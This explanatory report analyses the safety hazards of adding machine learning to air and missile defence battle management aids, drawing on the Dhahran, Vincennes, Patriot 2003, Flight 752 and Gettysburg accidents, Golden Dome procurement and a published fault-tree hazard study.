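# Safety hazards of machine learning in battle management aids for air and missile defence

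## What a battle management aid does and what changes when it learns

A battle management aid is software that helps an air defence crew work out what an incoming object is, whether to shoot at it and with which weapon. The crew may be on a warship, in the control van of a missile battery or in a national command post, and the object may be a ballistic missile, a cruise missile, an aircraft or a small drone. For decades engineers have programmed these aids with explicit instructions. Developers now want to use machine learning for parts of the job, so that the software learns its behaviour from data. This matters for safety because crews act on the aid's output within seconds and can seldom call back a missile after firing it. In safety engineering, a mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to one.

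### One engagement, from detection to kill assessment

Analysts divide an engagement into more or fewer steps depending on their purpose. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School project, starts from the US military's targeting cycle (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and uses a model of 28 functions. Four broader functions are enough to follow a hazard from its origin to its effect: sensing, deciding on a course of action, engaging and kill assessment.

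Suppose a coastal radar picks up an echo 25 km out. Software separates it from the echoes of waves, birds and rain, links it to the echoes that follow and opens a track, which is the system's running record of the object's position, speed and presumed identity. Identity is usually the hardest of these to establish. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio signal, and airliners broadcast their position and follow published routes. A missile does none of this, but transponders can fail and airliners can leave their routes, so a missing reply or an unusual path doesn't prove that the object is a missile. The rest of the engagement relies on the track, so a wrong identity affects the decision to fire.

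Next the aid ranks the tracks by danger, works out which launchers can reach them and proposes a course of action to the crew, such as which weapon should engage which track and when. Engaging means firing and, for many missiles, steering the interceptor with fresh radar data. The next step is kill assessment, the judgement of whether the shot destroyed the target, which is easy to get wrong because fragments also appear on radar. A crew that gets it wrong either lets the target fly on or fires another interceptor at wreckage.

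All of this has to happen between detection and impact. In an invented example, a missile flies straight at the defended site at constant speed, and radar first detects it 25 km from the site. It arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 m/s, or about 29 seconds at 850 m/s. The crew has less time than that to fire, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If the interceptor averages 900 m/s and must meet the missile at least 5 km from the site, the crew has to fire within about 61 seconds of detection against the slower missile and about 18 seconds against the faster one. If kill assessment takes five seconds, the crew can fire at the slower missile, check the result and fire again. The faster missile leaves no time for this, even if the crew fires at the instant of detection, so the crew must launch two interceptors at once or rely on a single shot.

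### Written rules and learned components

In *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Bonnie Johnson describes two ways to build software for this work. Johnson is a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School who earlier researched automated decision aids for naval combat systems and missile defence in industry. In rule-based software, which she calls a handcrafted knowledge system, engineers write human experts' knowledge as a long series of if-then instructions. To take an invented example, a rule might label a track hostile if it moves faster than 250 m/s, descends towards the defended area and gives no friendly reply. An engineer can read that rule, trace a wrong label to it and change it, although a large set of rules can still interact in ways nobody foresaw.

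A learned component has no such line to read. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, often many thousands of them, which training sets. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as recorded tracks marked airliner, drone or cruise missile. The program predicts an answer for each example, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats until the program does well enough on examples held back from training. Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. The program tries actions in a simulated battle, receives a score for the results and shifts towards actions that raise the score. The designer's choice of score therefore shapes the behaviour. If the score does not penalise wasting interceptors, training will not discourage the program from doing so.

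Classifying tracks is the most obvious job for a learned component, since it amounts to sorting objects by pattern. A learned component can also predict the engagement zone, the region within which a particular interceptor can reach a particular target. In a Brazilian military research paper, *Real-Time Surface-to-Air Missile Engagement Zone Prediction Using Simulation and Machine Learning* (2023), Dantas, Geraldo and colleagues simulated launches of two unnamed missiles against aircraft at varying heights, speeds and aspect angles (the angle the target presents to the launcher) and recorded the maximum range for each combination. They then trained three kinds of model to predict that range from the three inputs. The simulation took about 34 seconds per shot, longer than the flight of the faster missile described above, while each trained model took less than a hundredth of a second.

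Accuracy varied more than speed. In a first attempt with 3,000 samples per missile, many estimates were more than 10% off, mostly at aspect angles of 144 degrees and above, so the team generated far more data there and ended with 25,000 samples per missile. On cases held back from training, the average error over all angles for one missile was between 4.39% and 8.04%, depending on the method. For the other missile, a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, had an error of 0.21%. The same method had an error of 6.08% when trained and tested only on angles below 144 degrees. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because about a fifth of the all-angle test cases would also have come from angles below 144 degrees. A buyer would want to know the reason before relying on either figure.

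The simulated target also flew at constant speed and height and never reacted, unlike a pilot under fire. An average error does not distinguish estimates that are too long, which lead the crew to fire at something out of reach, from estimates that are too short, which lead it to hold fire when it could have hit.

Assigning weapons to tracks is a different sort of problem, one of sheer number. With eight interceptors and ten tracks there are 10⁸, or a hundred million, ways to give each interceptor a track. The usual aim is to minimise expected damage:

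D = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here Vⱼ is the damage track j would do if nothing stopped it, pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor i destroys it, and the product runs over the interceptors sent at that track. If shots fail independently, two shots with a 70% chance each leave 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the expected damage. Conventional optimisation can be used to minimise this sum, and reinforcement learning has been proposed as a faster method for large raids when time is short. Both methods depend on pᵢⱼ, so if that number comes from a learned model of the engagement zone, the model's error passes into the assignment with no sign of it on the crew's screen.

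Developers have also proposed using language models, programs trained on large bodies of text to produce more text, to draft courses of action. A commander could describe the situation and the constraints in words and receive several options. This flexibility is attractive, but a fluent plan may rely on a launcher that is empty or facing the wrong way. Rule-based software can check for that kind of mistake, though checking whether the plan rests on a sensible reading of the enemy's intentions is much harder.

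### Two opposite mishaps

An air defence crew can do harm by shooting at a friendly or civilian object (a mistaken shot) or by failing to stop a hostile one (a missed threat). Most safety questions about a learned component are about which of these errors it makes more likely, and when.

Lowering one tends to raise the other because harmless and hostile objects overlap in everything a sensor can measure. For example, a classifier might give each track a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be hostile, and a crew might shoot whenever the score passes a threshold. The following invented figures cover 1,000 tracks, 100 of them hostile.

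| Threshold for shooting | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks shot at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of mishap for the other, and where to put it is a judgement about harm. If p is the probability that the track is hostile, shooting does less expected harm than holding fire when p × (harm of a missed threat) exceeds (1 − p) × (harm of a mistaken shot). The threshold is then the harm of a mistaken shot divided by the sum of the two harms. It is 0.5 for someone who thinks the mishaps equally bad and 0.9 for someone who thinks a mistaken shot nine times worse. There is good reason to set different thresholds for a ship under attack and a battery beside a civil airport in peacetime.

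The rule works only if the score is an accurate probability, and that depends on what proportion of tracks are hostile. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a raid where half the tracks are hostile, 99% of its flags are right. In peacetime, with one hostile track in a thousand, 100,000 tracks produce 99 correct flags and 999 false ones. About nine flags in ten are then wrong, so it would be dangerous to rely on the same software.

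Better sensors or a better model can lower both risks. Waiting can too, since another ten seconds of radar data may show what the object is, but that is more than half of the 18 seconds the crew had against the faster missile. Uncertainty can also make a crew more likely to hold fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. A one-way attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the strike killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

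### Who acts, the crew or the software

The harm a wrong output can do depends on how much control a person has over the weapon. Some aids only recommend, and nothing happens until a person agrees, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". Others act unless a person stops them, with the human "on the loop", and a third kind acts alone. A distracted or overloaded operator may not respond in time, which tends to cause a missed threat with the first kind of aid and a mistaken shot with the second.

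A single aid can mix these modes. It might open and merge tracks on its own, recommend an identity for each track, and fire at incoming rockets unless someone intervenes. The same aid might need explicit consent to fire at anything the size of an aircraft. A mode's label also describes how the aid was designed, which may differ from how it works in practice. A person with four seconds to approve a recommendation may have no basis for refusing it, so researchers run experiments with operators instead of assuming that the consent step works as designed.

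The mode can also change with the situation. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote General Michael Guetlein, who runs the US Golden Dome missile shield programme, as saying in September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. They support the programme and accept that no chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time available. But they worry that nobody has said who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system takes on by itself after that, or what happens once an adversary learns what triggers the switch.

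One proposed model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning with no human in the chain because officials wrote and rehearsed the rules in advance. Writing the rules in advance is good advice, but the comparison is limited because a false engagement may kill whoever is in the aircraft, while a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

### Why tactical defence is hard for learning systems

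Johnson gives four reasons: the decisions are complex, data are scarce, engineers lack settled methods for building such systems, and an adversary is working against them.

Johnson compares the complexity of six uses of AI by factors such as uncertainty, time available, number of resources and margin for error. She rates loan approval and advertising as fairly simple because data are plentiful, the situation is stable, and an auditor can revisit a bad loan. A poor medical diagnosis can do serious harm, but there is often time for another opinion. Self-driving cars have short timelines and little room for error. She rates military tactical decisions as extreme on every factor. These ratings are her judgement, not measurements, and a narrow task such as predicting a missile's range is easier than the whole tactical problem. Still, the comparison explains why success in commercial products is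 little evidence of how an air defence aid will perform.

Data are scarce because some recordings are classified, some sensor data are never saved, and some events have never happened. Developers must simulate those events or stage them in exercises and war games. The data they do get are also hard to validate. Rule-based software needs data too, for checking, but a learned component gets its behaviour from its data, so missing training data leave gaps in that behaviour that no engineer chose.

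Johnson argues that established engineering methods assume the builders of a traditional system can foresee its output for a given input and conditions. A system that keeps adapting breaks that assumption, and she suggests that validation may have to continue during operations. She also expects new failure modes that arrive suddenly and whose causes are hard to find. Her contrast fits less well for a frozen model, whose parameters do not change in service. Such a model may well give identical outputs for identical inputs, but its builders may be unable to predict its output for an input nobody has tried.

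The adversary makes the other difficulties worse. An opponent can try to corrupt the training data or the live feed, and keeps introducing faster and stealthier weapons and new countermeasures. A self-driving car also meets situations its makers did not anticipate, but other drivers are not usually looking for situations it handles badly.

### What governments are buying and testing in 2026

Golden Dome, which President Trump announced days into his second term, is meant to join sensors and interceptors on land, at sea, in the air and in orbit into a shield over the United States. Its command-and-control software would serve as a battle management aid on a national scale. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that, as of March 2026, nine firms were building the software under separate contracts, with the government as lead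 integrator. Anduril and Palantir are among the companies involved, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in GovCon Wire's *Anduril, Palantir Help Advance Golden Dome Software*. Guetlein said that a live demonstration had shown the network to be "comparable" to what the Army and the Missile Defense Agency already had. This is the programme's own assessment, and he gave no details to support it.

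Larger tests followed, including one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports. His public remarks did not cover how well the software chooses what to send over those links, and it can choose wrongly even when the links work perfectly. Gopalaswamy and Dant go further, finding awards for interceptors, satellites and launches but none for the rule that connects sensor to shooter or for the test that would prove it. Since nine firms hold contracts for the command system, this criticism applies at most to that rule and its proof, not to command software in general.

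Officials aim to use AI in Golden Dome. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, has said that an open design is meant to let the programme incorporate it, and a senior officer of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, has called for an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. In October 2026 the Army had earmarked an air defence unit for Golden Dome, but planners were still working out the concept of operations and much of the 2027 money depended on a disputed budget bill, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). The Pentagon wants an early version in the field by the end of 2027 and a fuller one by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first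 stage could be largely existing missile defences with additions. If so, the early system may contain little machine learning.

The clearest public request for learned components comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation with a deadline of 24 September 2026, seeks prototypes that fuse radar, video, satellite imagery and intelligence reports, and tell closely spaced objects apart. Each output must include a confidence score and a record of where its data came from, and vendors must document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. The alerts should suit all three modes, from an analyst in the loop to fully automated workflows. DIU allows five seconds between receiving data and displaying them, with a goal of two. The hypothetical missile,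 flying at 850 m/s, would travel more than 4 km in five seconds.

Northrop Grumman said in July that it would work with the AI firm Camgian on integrated air and missile defence, and BAE has partnered with Scale AI, according to the Military Times report on the solicitation. Neither the firms' announcements nor the Golden Dome statements mention a learned component that crews already use to choose engagements. Classified or foreign systems may be more advanced.

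A learned component could, however, be added to an existing system as one of many software updates. In *US Army's air defense modernization boss on missiles, machine learning* (Judson, 2024), Colonel William Parker said the Army was considering software upgrades to add capability to its Integrated Battle Command System, which already had approval for full-rate production. DIU's solicitation provides for this kind of continuing change. It requires software that updates its models of weapons' performance in real time, and it favours vendors who can automate the retraining and deployment of their own models.

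## Accidents with air defence systems that did not learn

Crews using rule-based air defence software have shot down airliners and friendly jets, and one missile battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 people. These accidents are the baseline for judging a learned component. Machine learning did not cause the hazards they revealed, though it may reduce or worsen them.

### Dhahran, 1991: an error in the clock

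On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

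When the radar detected something that flew like a Scud, the software predicted where it would be at the next look. It then processed only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the target's speed and on the time, which the clock counted in whole tenths of a second. To get seconds, the software had to multiply the count by 0.1. That number has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Each tenth of a second therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was:

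3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

GAO gives the resulting shift in the range gate as 687 metres, which implies a target moving at about 2,000 m/s. At 3,750 mph, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. Both shifts are far larger than the 137 metres at which the target left the gate.

An error in the clock would cancel out if it affected every time measurement equally. The Patriot's error did not cancel out, according to Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), because programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software and missed others, so the software was comparing times that no longer matched.

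On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose the target at a shift of 50%, which would take 20 hours if the shift grew in proportion to time. Officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The battery's crew therefore did not know that 100 hours was over the limit, although a restart of 60 to 90 seconds would have reset the clock. According to GAO, the new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), citing Army documents, reports that it reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February.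 Both dates can be right if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran.

A learned classifier would not have fixed this fault, because the Scud's echo lay outside the gate and would never have reached the classifier. Replacing the prediction step with a learned model could have made the fault harder to find. Patriot's designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place, so the training data would probably have covered only short runs. When tracking got worse, engineers would have had to look for the cause in the data and the model as well as the clock. A simple hand-coded check, such as a warning to restart whenever tracked objects kept drifting from the centre of the gate, would have been more useful.

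### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The recorded data in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradict the common account that the ship's Aegis combat system mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Navy leaders had feared for weeks that Aegis was at fault, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*.

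Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar picked up the airliner 87 km away. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as the aircraft crossed the coast. About three minutes after detection, the identification supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator typed that label onto the large display. The ship repeatedly broadcast warnings, but the pilot did not answer and was probably not monitoring them. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain had planned to fire at 37 km but waited until the aircraft was about 18 km away. Just over seven minutes passed between detection and impact.

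The supervisor's mistake began with a transponder reply. He interrogated aircraft through a separate control unit, which received replies from a patch of sky that did not move with the track he had selected. For almost 90 seconds he left that patch over Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, while the airliner flew away from it. The unit then showed a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's team thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The only code Aegis recorded for the airliner was the civilian one that the airport had assigned.

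The crew also got the altitude wrong. Aegis recorded a steady climb to 13,500 feet, but in the last minute a console operator called out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air defence adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect. The large display could not show altitude in real time, so the captain could not easily see that the report was wrong.

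Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired had he relied on it alone. He also found that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had. The senior officers who reviewed his report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone had been decisive. He added that the crew would probably have treated an unidentified aircraft the same way as an F-14.

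These findings call for caution because the military was judging its own officers and equipment. However, they also contradicted its first account. Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out. Fogarty also recommended that the Navy consider improving the equipment by showing altitude on the large display and making the interrogation patch follow the selected track. Crowe noted that the makers had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, so the software had made no identification that could be wrong.

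A learned classifier might have helped by combining the climb, the civilian code and the position inside the corridor, and showing "probable airliner" on the large display. But the evidence was less clear than it looks in hindsight. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and flew along commercial routes. The flight had left 27 minutes late, so the timetable was a poor guide. Speed would not have helped much either, because the airliner was flying at about 710 km/h, and Fogarty gives 650 to 740 km/h for an F-14 on patrol and 650 to 685 km/h for a climbing Airbus.

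A classifier's inputs would also have mattered. The recorded track alone would have given it the correct code and altitude. If it had also used operators' entries, it would have received the false F-14 label and might have returned that label to the crew as apparent confirmation. Even a correct classification might not have prevented the launch, because several consoles already showed the correct altitude.

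### Two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003: rules that matched friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot software labelled friendly aircraft as hostile, an error Aegis had not made. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, was heading straight for the battery. The Tornado sent no reply identifying itself as friendly, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

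The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the classification criteria were too broad. Engineers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked the wider air picture. Their training had also put little emphasis on spotting false alarms.

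On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised unreliable identification equipment, the lack of a shared air picture and a largely automatic style of operation that taught crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each hostile missile, even a low rate of false labels was dangerous, for the same reason that most of the hypothetical classifier's peacetime flags were wrong.

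The Tornado accident is the best argument for a learned component among these accidents. A classifier trained on local air traffic could have learned what a jet descending towards its own runway looks like, which the worldwide criteria did not capture. But developers would have had few, if any, recordings of anti-radiation missiles attacking a Patriot, so they would have had to simulate those attacks.

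A learned classifier would have been harder to repair after the accident. Engineers could narrow the written criteria, but they would have had to retrain a learned classifier and then check that it still recognised real missiles.

### Flight 752, 2020: a misaligned launcher

On 8 January 2020 an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. A Guards commander later said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile.

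Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board said in its final report (2021) that the crew had moved the air defence unit and failed to realign it. The directions on its display were wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the capital from the south-west. The operator reported the target, received no answer and fired without the required permission.

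Iranian investigators produced this account of a launch by their own country's forces, and outsiders could not inspect the launcher's records. A Canadian government forensic team (2021) found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but said Iran had not backed up its explanation. The team also blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open to civilian flights during the alert.

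If the Iranian explanation is right, a learned component would probably not have corrected the misalignment that caused the accident. It would have received the same rotated track, and training might have taught it to flag an object heading for Tehran during an alert. Software could have caught the misalignment without machine learning, by using simple geometry to compare the unit's tracks with those of air traffic control, since every departing airliner would have been off by the same angle.

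### USS Gettysburg, 2024: missing identification

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the 152-page Navy investigation in detail.

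The equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and aircraft, went down regularly, including for about three hours on the evening of the accident. The identification system had recurring faults that the strike group had largely not repaired. A late change of plan had sent more jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles, and the cruiser's captain told investigators that this surprised him. His crew believed that Link 16 and the identification system were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed.

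The two jets were therefore labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew mistook the first jet, which was approaching its carrier to land, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain had still not ordered a ceasefire almost five minutes after the engagement was first reported.

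Investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain of his command in January 2025. The Navy's summary lists too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group among the causes. The group had exercised together for only a couple of days at a time, and one official told investigators there had been no chance to learn from what went wrong. The public version of the investigation leaves out many conclusions, so it is hard to judge whether the ship's software contributed to the wrong label.

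Machine learning could have made this accident more or less likely. A model given the carrier's flight plan and landing pattern might have recognised that the two jets were returning to land. But a model trained mostly on data from working equipment could have learned that friendly aircraft nearly always identify themselves. It might then have treated the lack of identification as strong evidence of a threat, when the equipment had simply failed. Developers could reduce this risk by including such failures in the training data and by giving the model a list of the systems that are down. The crew needed the same information, which a simple warning light could have provided.

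### What learning adds

In an April 2026 policy paper, ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot at least failed in ways that engineers could trace afterwards. This is true of Dhahran, where GAO's auditors examined the machine instructions that caused the error, but less true of the other cases. Fogarty's team could not recover what the captain had done at his console, because that part of Aegis kept no usable record. US commanders in the Gulf War had chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown. Tracing an accident requires good records as well as readable software, and a frozen model with complete records could be easier to investigate than a rule-based system with none. Investigators could replay the model's inputs and see what it did, though they might still struggle to explain why.

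ARI is more convincing when it says that a learned model can give confident answers in conditions unlike its training data. A written rule can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as one did in the Tornado accident, but people can read it beforehand and consider what else would satisfy it.

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists faulty or outdated training data, operators who distrust the aid, and aids that disagree with one another as possible sources of failure. Only the training data problem is specific to machine learning, since operators can distrust any machine and two rule-based aids can disagree. The accidents also show that crews can trust a system too little or too much. The Vincennes crew believed one another over their own readouts, while the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the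 software.

The table separates what the accidents had already shown from what a learned component would add.

| Source of the hazard | Inherited from automation | Added by learning |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaching the software | Failed transponders, lost data links and a misaligned launcher gave a false picture (Tornado, Gettysburg, Flight 752) | Faulty or outdated training data can distort the output even when the live information is correct |
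| Classification | Written criteria were broad enough to include friendly aircraft (Tornado) | Nobody wrote the boundary between friendly and hostile, so nobody can read it in advance to see what it includes |
| Unplanned conditions | The battery ran far longer than its designers expected (Dhahran) | The model may give a confident answer about a situation missing from its training data |
| Crew and display | Crews had minutes or less, and the main display lacked a vital fact (Vincennes) | A confidence score may look like a probability without being an accurate one |
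| Repair | Corrected software arrived too late (Dhahran) | Retraining to fix one error can change the model's answers elsewhere |
| Investigation | Missing recordings left gaps in the evidence (Vincennes, Dhahran) | Investigators may reproduce a wrong answer and still find no single instruction that caused it |

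## Listing the hazards and rating their risk

In a hazard analysis, engineers try to find hazards before they cause an accident, rate them and decide how much work each one deserves. Cruz and colleagues did this for battle management aids with learned components. Their team of five included two Missile Defense Agency employees and a Marine Corps pilot. Their method is a good starting point for anyone building an aid, but their ratings are much less reliable.

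### From functions to failure modes

Cruz and colleagues first divide an engagement into the functions of sensing, communicating, engaging and kill assessment. Communicating includes working out a course of action, so the division is close to the one in the coastal radar example. They then break each function into steps and ask how each step could go wrong. Sensing, for instance, consists of detecting, tracking and identifying. The aid might miss one threat among several, lose a track, mistake one type of weapon for another or label a friendly aircraft as a threat.

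This produced 30 safety concerns, nine for sensing and seven for each of the other functions. Some are easy to overlook. For example, a correct kill assessment is useless if news of a miss arrives too late for a second shot.

The team then sorted the concerns into four types of failure:

- An operational failure is a breakdown in equipment, in the links between systems or in written procedures.
- A programming failure is an error in the learned component, such as labelling a hostile track harmless.
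- An adversarial failure is the enemy's doing, whether by destroying a sensor, breaking into a network or teaching the aid that a dangerous object is harmless.
- A human-machine failure arises when a person misreads the aid or doesn't trust it.

A concern can belong to several types. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a threat, for instance, could be a programming, adversarial or human-machine failure.

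"Programming" is an awkward name for behaviour that nobody programmed. It covers coding mistakes, gaps in the training data and confident wrong answers about unfamiliar objects. Engineers would fix a coding mistake by changing a line and a gap by collecting data, but they might have to stop using the aid for unfamiliar objects. Because each problem needs a different response, an analyst working on a real aid should list the three separately.

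The next tool, the fault tree, works backwards from a mishap to the hazards that could cause it, then to the failure modes behind each hazard. Some branches need one failure, while others need several at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aid wrongly recommends firing at one airliner in 1,000 and that the crew misses one such error in ten. The mishap needs both failures, so if they are independent it happens to one airliner in 10,000. If the crew's only information comes from the aid, the crew will notice hardly any of its errors and the risk will rise towards one in 1,000.

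Cruz and colleagues drew fault trees for three scenarios: a ballistic missile attack in which the crew distrusts the aid, a drone swarm that the aid has learned to classify as harmless, and an attack on an airfield. The trees contain 29 failure modes, and many belong to more than one type. Nineteen are at least partly operational, 15 involve programming, eight involve people's use of the aid and only two are adversarial.

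Two is a low count for a system used against enemies, and it probably reflects the choice of scenarios more than the size of the danger. *Weapons Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021) summarises a Navy-funded project on the same kind of hazard. The project team found no viable published defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker crafts so that a neural network gives the wrong output. The team improved on earlier defences but did not claim to have solved the problem.

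### Two aids that disagree

In the airfield scenario, a Patriot battery protects a forward base that houses friendly aircraft. THAAD, a longer-range missile defence system, covers the base and a nearby city, and US fighters patrol overhead. Enemy bombers launch cruise missiles from too far away for the local sensors to detect them. Early-warning radars elsewhere in the region do detect the threats, and the information reaches two aids. The strategic aid, which takes the wider view of a higher headquarters, recommends dealing with the bombers. The tactical aid at the base chooses the cruise missiles instead.

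Both aids could be right. The bombers may be able to launch more missiles, but the missiles already in the air will arrive first. The two aids could be using different values of Vⱼ in the formula for expected damage, where Vⱼ is the damage each track would do if nothing stopped it.

Cruz and colleagues describe this disagreement as bias. They compare it to a training method for decision trees that stops searching once it finds a small tree that fits the data. The comparison is not very helpful, because two flawless aids with different goals would still disagree. A commander has to decide which goal comes first, since better training data would not settle the matter.

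The fault tree for this scenario begins with a successful attack on the base. Either nobody addressed the threat, or somebody did but failed to neutralise it. The table lists the failure modes under each hazard and the team's risk ratings.

| Hazard | Level | Failure mode | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat not addressed | Strategic | Aid cannot process the other aid's disagreement | High | Serious | High |
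| Threat not addressed | Strategic | Aid updates its recommendation too late | Medium-low | Serious | Moderate |
| Threat not addressed | Tactical | Mistrust of the strategic aid's recommendation | Medium-low | Critical | Moderate |
| Threat not addressed | Tactical | No adequate procedure for disagreement | Medium-high | Critical | High |
| Threat not addressed | Tactical | Nobody tells the strategic aid what the base is doing | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
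| Threat not neutralised | Strategic | Aid recommends an ineffective assignment of forces | High | Critical | High |
| Threat not neutralised | Tactical | Base chooses ineffective forces | High | Critical | High |

Most of these disagreements could also happen between two rule-based aids. Machine learning makes them harder to predict, because engineers no longer have two sets of written criteria to compare for conflicts. Retraining one aid could also create a disagreement that was absent when engineers tested the pair.

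The proposed remedies are sensible: common requirements across the armed services, real-time messages, time limits for recommendations and tests of whether the aids work together. They do not settle which aid should prevail, and the team recommended a further study of how AI should fit into the command structure. A written rule could settle part of that question without machine learning. A hypothetical rule might let the base decide about anything due to hit it within two minutes and leave everything else to the higher headquarters.

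Aids can also do harm by agreeing. In another invented example, four missiles approach a base and two aids control two interceptors each. Every interceptor has a 0.8 chance of a kill. If the aids divide the missiles between them and fire once at each, 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 missiles get through on average. Now suppose both aids judge the same two missiles to be the most dangerous, and neither receives word of what the other is doing. Each of those two missiles survives with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and nothing is fired at the remaining two:

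(2 × 0.04) + (2 × 1) = 2.08

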